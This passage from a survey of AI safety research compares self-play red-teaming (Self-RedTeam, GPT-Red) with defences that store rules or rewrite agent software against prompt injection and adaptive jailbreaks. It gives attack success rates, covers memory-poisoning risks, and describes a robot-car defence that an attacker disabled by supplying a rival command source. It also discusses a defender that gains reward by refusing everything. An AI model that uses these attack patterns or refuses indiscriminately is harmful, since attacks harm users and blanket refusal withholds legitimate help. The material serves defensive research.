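| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker gets the opposite of these rewards. If every request were harmful, a defender that refused everything would get the maximum of 2 points each time. With an even mix of harmful and harmless requests, it would average only 1 point, while a defender that told them apart would still get 2. The attacker also earns a bonus for not changing whether a request is harmful, which keeps the mix balanced.

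Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe answer to every request. Their proof assumes a simpler reward, in which refusing always earns 0 and unsafe answers earn less than 0. The defender could refuse everything, so its equilibrium return must be at least 0. If some request earned the defender less than that return, the attacker would switch to that request, and the policies wouldn't be in equilibrium. Every request must therefore earn the defender at least 0. The argument is correct, but "safe" means safe according to the classifier, and training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

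Giving one network two opposing goals can make training unstable. Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalise the advantages separately for red and blue, so that each attempt is compared only with others from the same role.

They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B. In the "Fixed attacks" version, only the defender learned, from a stored set of requests. They also trained both versions on ordinary conversation, because without it the conversation-quality score fell from about 37 to between 21 and 23.

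| Training | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks | 12.2% | 50.5% | 35.5 |
| Self-play | 8.0% | 37.2% | 38.1 |

The defender trained against fixed attacks quickly reached near-perfect harmlessness on the training data, where it looked better than the self-play defender. But it did worse than the self-play defender on these outside benchmarks because it had overfit to past exercises.

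The paper also gives figures for the kind of collapse that *GPT-Red* reports without data. When only the attacker learned, it used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. The untrained model also assigned much lower probability to the self-play attacks, so they probably include methods it wouldn't have produced by itself.

Adaptive attacks remain a serious problem for Self-RedTeam. X-Teaming, an automated attacker that plans over several turns of conversation, succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B 76% of the time before self-play training and 66% afterwards. The paper's headline claim of safety gains of up to 95% appears to come from plain harmful requests to a Llama model that was already good at refusing them. The success rate of those requests fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

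Judging the results with the same classifier used in training could have inflated them, so Liu and colleagues also trained with one classifier and tested with another. Most safety scores were slightly better than with the original classifier. The X-Teaming test used a third judge. The gains are therefore not just an artifact of using one particular judge.

A shared model uses fewer resources, but the deployed defender has also been trained to write attacks. OpenAI avoids this by keeping GPT-Red separate. Later research systems have also split the roles, partly to stop the two goals from interfering with each other. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites MAGIC as an example.

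### Defences that learn without changing weights

Retraining a model takes time, and many organisations use models whose weights they can't change. Several systems from 2026 therefore keep the weights fixed and store what they learn as text or code.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) turns an agent's failures into stored security rules. After each episode, a language model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If so, another step turns the failure into a rule that describes when it applies, what to look for and how to respond. The system groups similar rules under a more general one. At the start of the next task, it finds up to three relevant rules and adds them, along with the general rules above them, to the agent's instructions.

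On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents that use tools, this reduced attack success against DeepSeek V4 Flash from 49% to 0.42%, compared with 3.7% for the best competing defence. The agent completed as many ordinary tasks as before. Because the system writes a rule only after an attack succeeds, the rules written after a few successful attacks must have stopped nearly all the others. This suggests that the benchmark's attacks resemble one another.

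The rules also helped against adaptive jailbreaks. X-Teaming's success rate fell from 50% to 7.8%, but another adaptive attack still succeeded 17.8% of the time. These results aren't comparable with Self-RedTeam's because the models and test conditions differ.

Le and colleagues emptied the memory before each benchmark. Their results therefore show how quickly the agent learns within one set of attacks, but not whether rules from one set help with another, or whether the agent can still retrieve the right rule after a year of additions. The judge was the same model as the agent, run in a separate call, so the two may miss the same attacks.

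In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) instead rewrite the software that controls what the model reads and which of its proposed actions go ahead. After each failed episode, a language model identifies the component responsible and changes it as little as possible. On held-out tasks from the same benchmark, the rewritten software allowed 1.0% of indirect injections and 15.4% of direct ones, and the agent still completed at least 91.9% of ordinary tasks. Blocking an action in software has an advantage over adding advice to a prompt, because the block still works if an injection persuades the model to attempt the action.

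Storing defences does not necessarily prevent an arms race. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write attack and defence programs for a simulated car over eight generations. In the third generation, blue added a program that took over the controls when something interfered with the car, and the car reached its goal in all five test drives. But the program switched itself off if it detected another source of commands. In the fourth generation, red deliberately supplied one, and the car crashed.

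Overall, 18 of 40 drives reached the goal. In a second study, a walking robot reached the goal in only 11 of 90 trials when the attack was strong enough to stop an undefended robot. Benaharon and colleagues ran each study once, so the exact rates mean little, but they sensibly recommend checking every new defence against old attacks. This is easier with programs than with weights, since old versions of a program are small and people can read what changed.

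A perfect score also doesn't show that the stored defence did anything. ACEA is an arena in which red and blue systems play repeated rounds and can receive written hints based on earlier ones. In one 30-round run, a deliberately minimal defence scored perfectly without blocking any attacks, because the underlying model refused them all. Shen and colleagues therefore also report how many attacks the defence itself stopped.

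### Cost, forgetting and overfitting

| Approach | Cost | Forgetting | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | A training run on the scale of a production model's | Earlier models stay among red's opponents, but new training can still overwrite blue's old defences | Varied attacks, most of them from one attacker |
| Self-RedTeam | 44–48% more time than training on fixed attacks, with no extra GPU memory | The model faces only its current self, so old attacks can disappear from training | Less than with fixed attacks, but adaptive attackers still often succeed |
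| Stored rules or rewritten software | No retraining, but extra model calls and sometimes longer prompts | Old lessons remain unless an edit removes them or the search misses them | Lessons come from attacks that have already succeeded |

Stored rules are the obvious first choice for an organisation that only uses someone else's model, because they can take effect after one incident, while a new training run may take weeks. A company that trains its own models has more reason to pay for a learning attacker, which can find weaknesses before anyone exploits them. The two approaches also work together, since a rule can guard against a new attack until the next training run includes it.

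Stored rules give attackers a new target. Le and colleagues note that poisoned memories can compromise an agent across sessions. If an attacker can influence what the judge records, one bad episode could add a rule that does harm in every later episode, so changes to the rules need checking as carefully as changes to the model.
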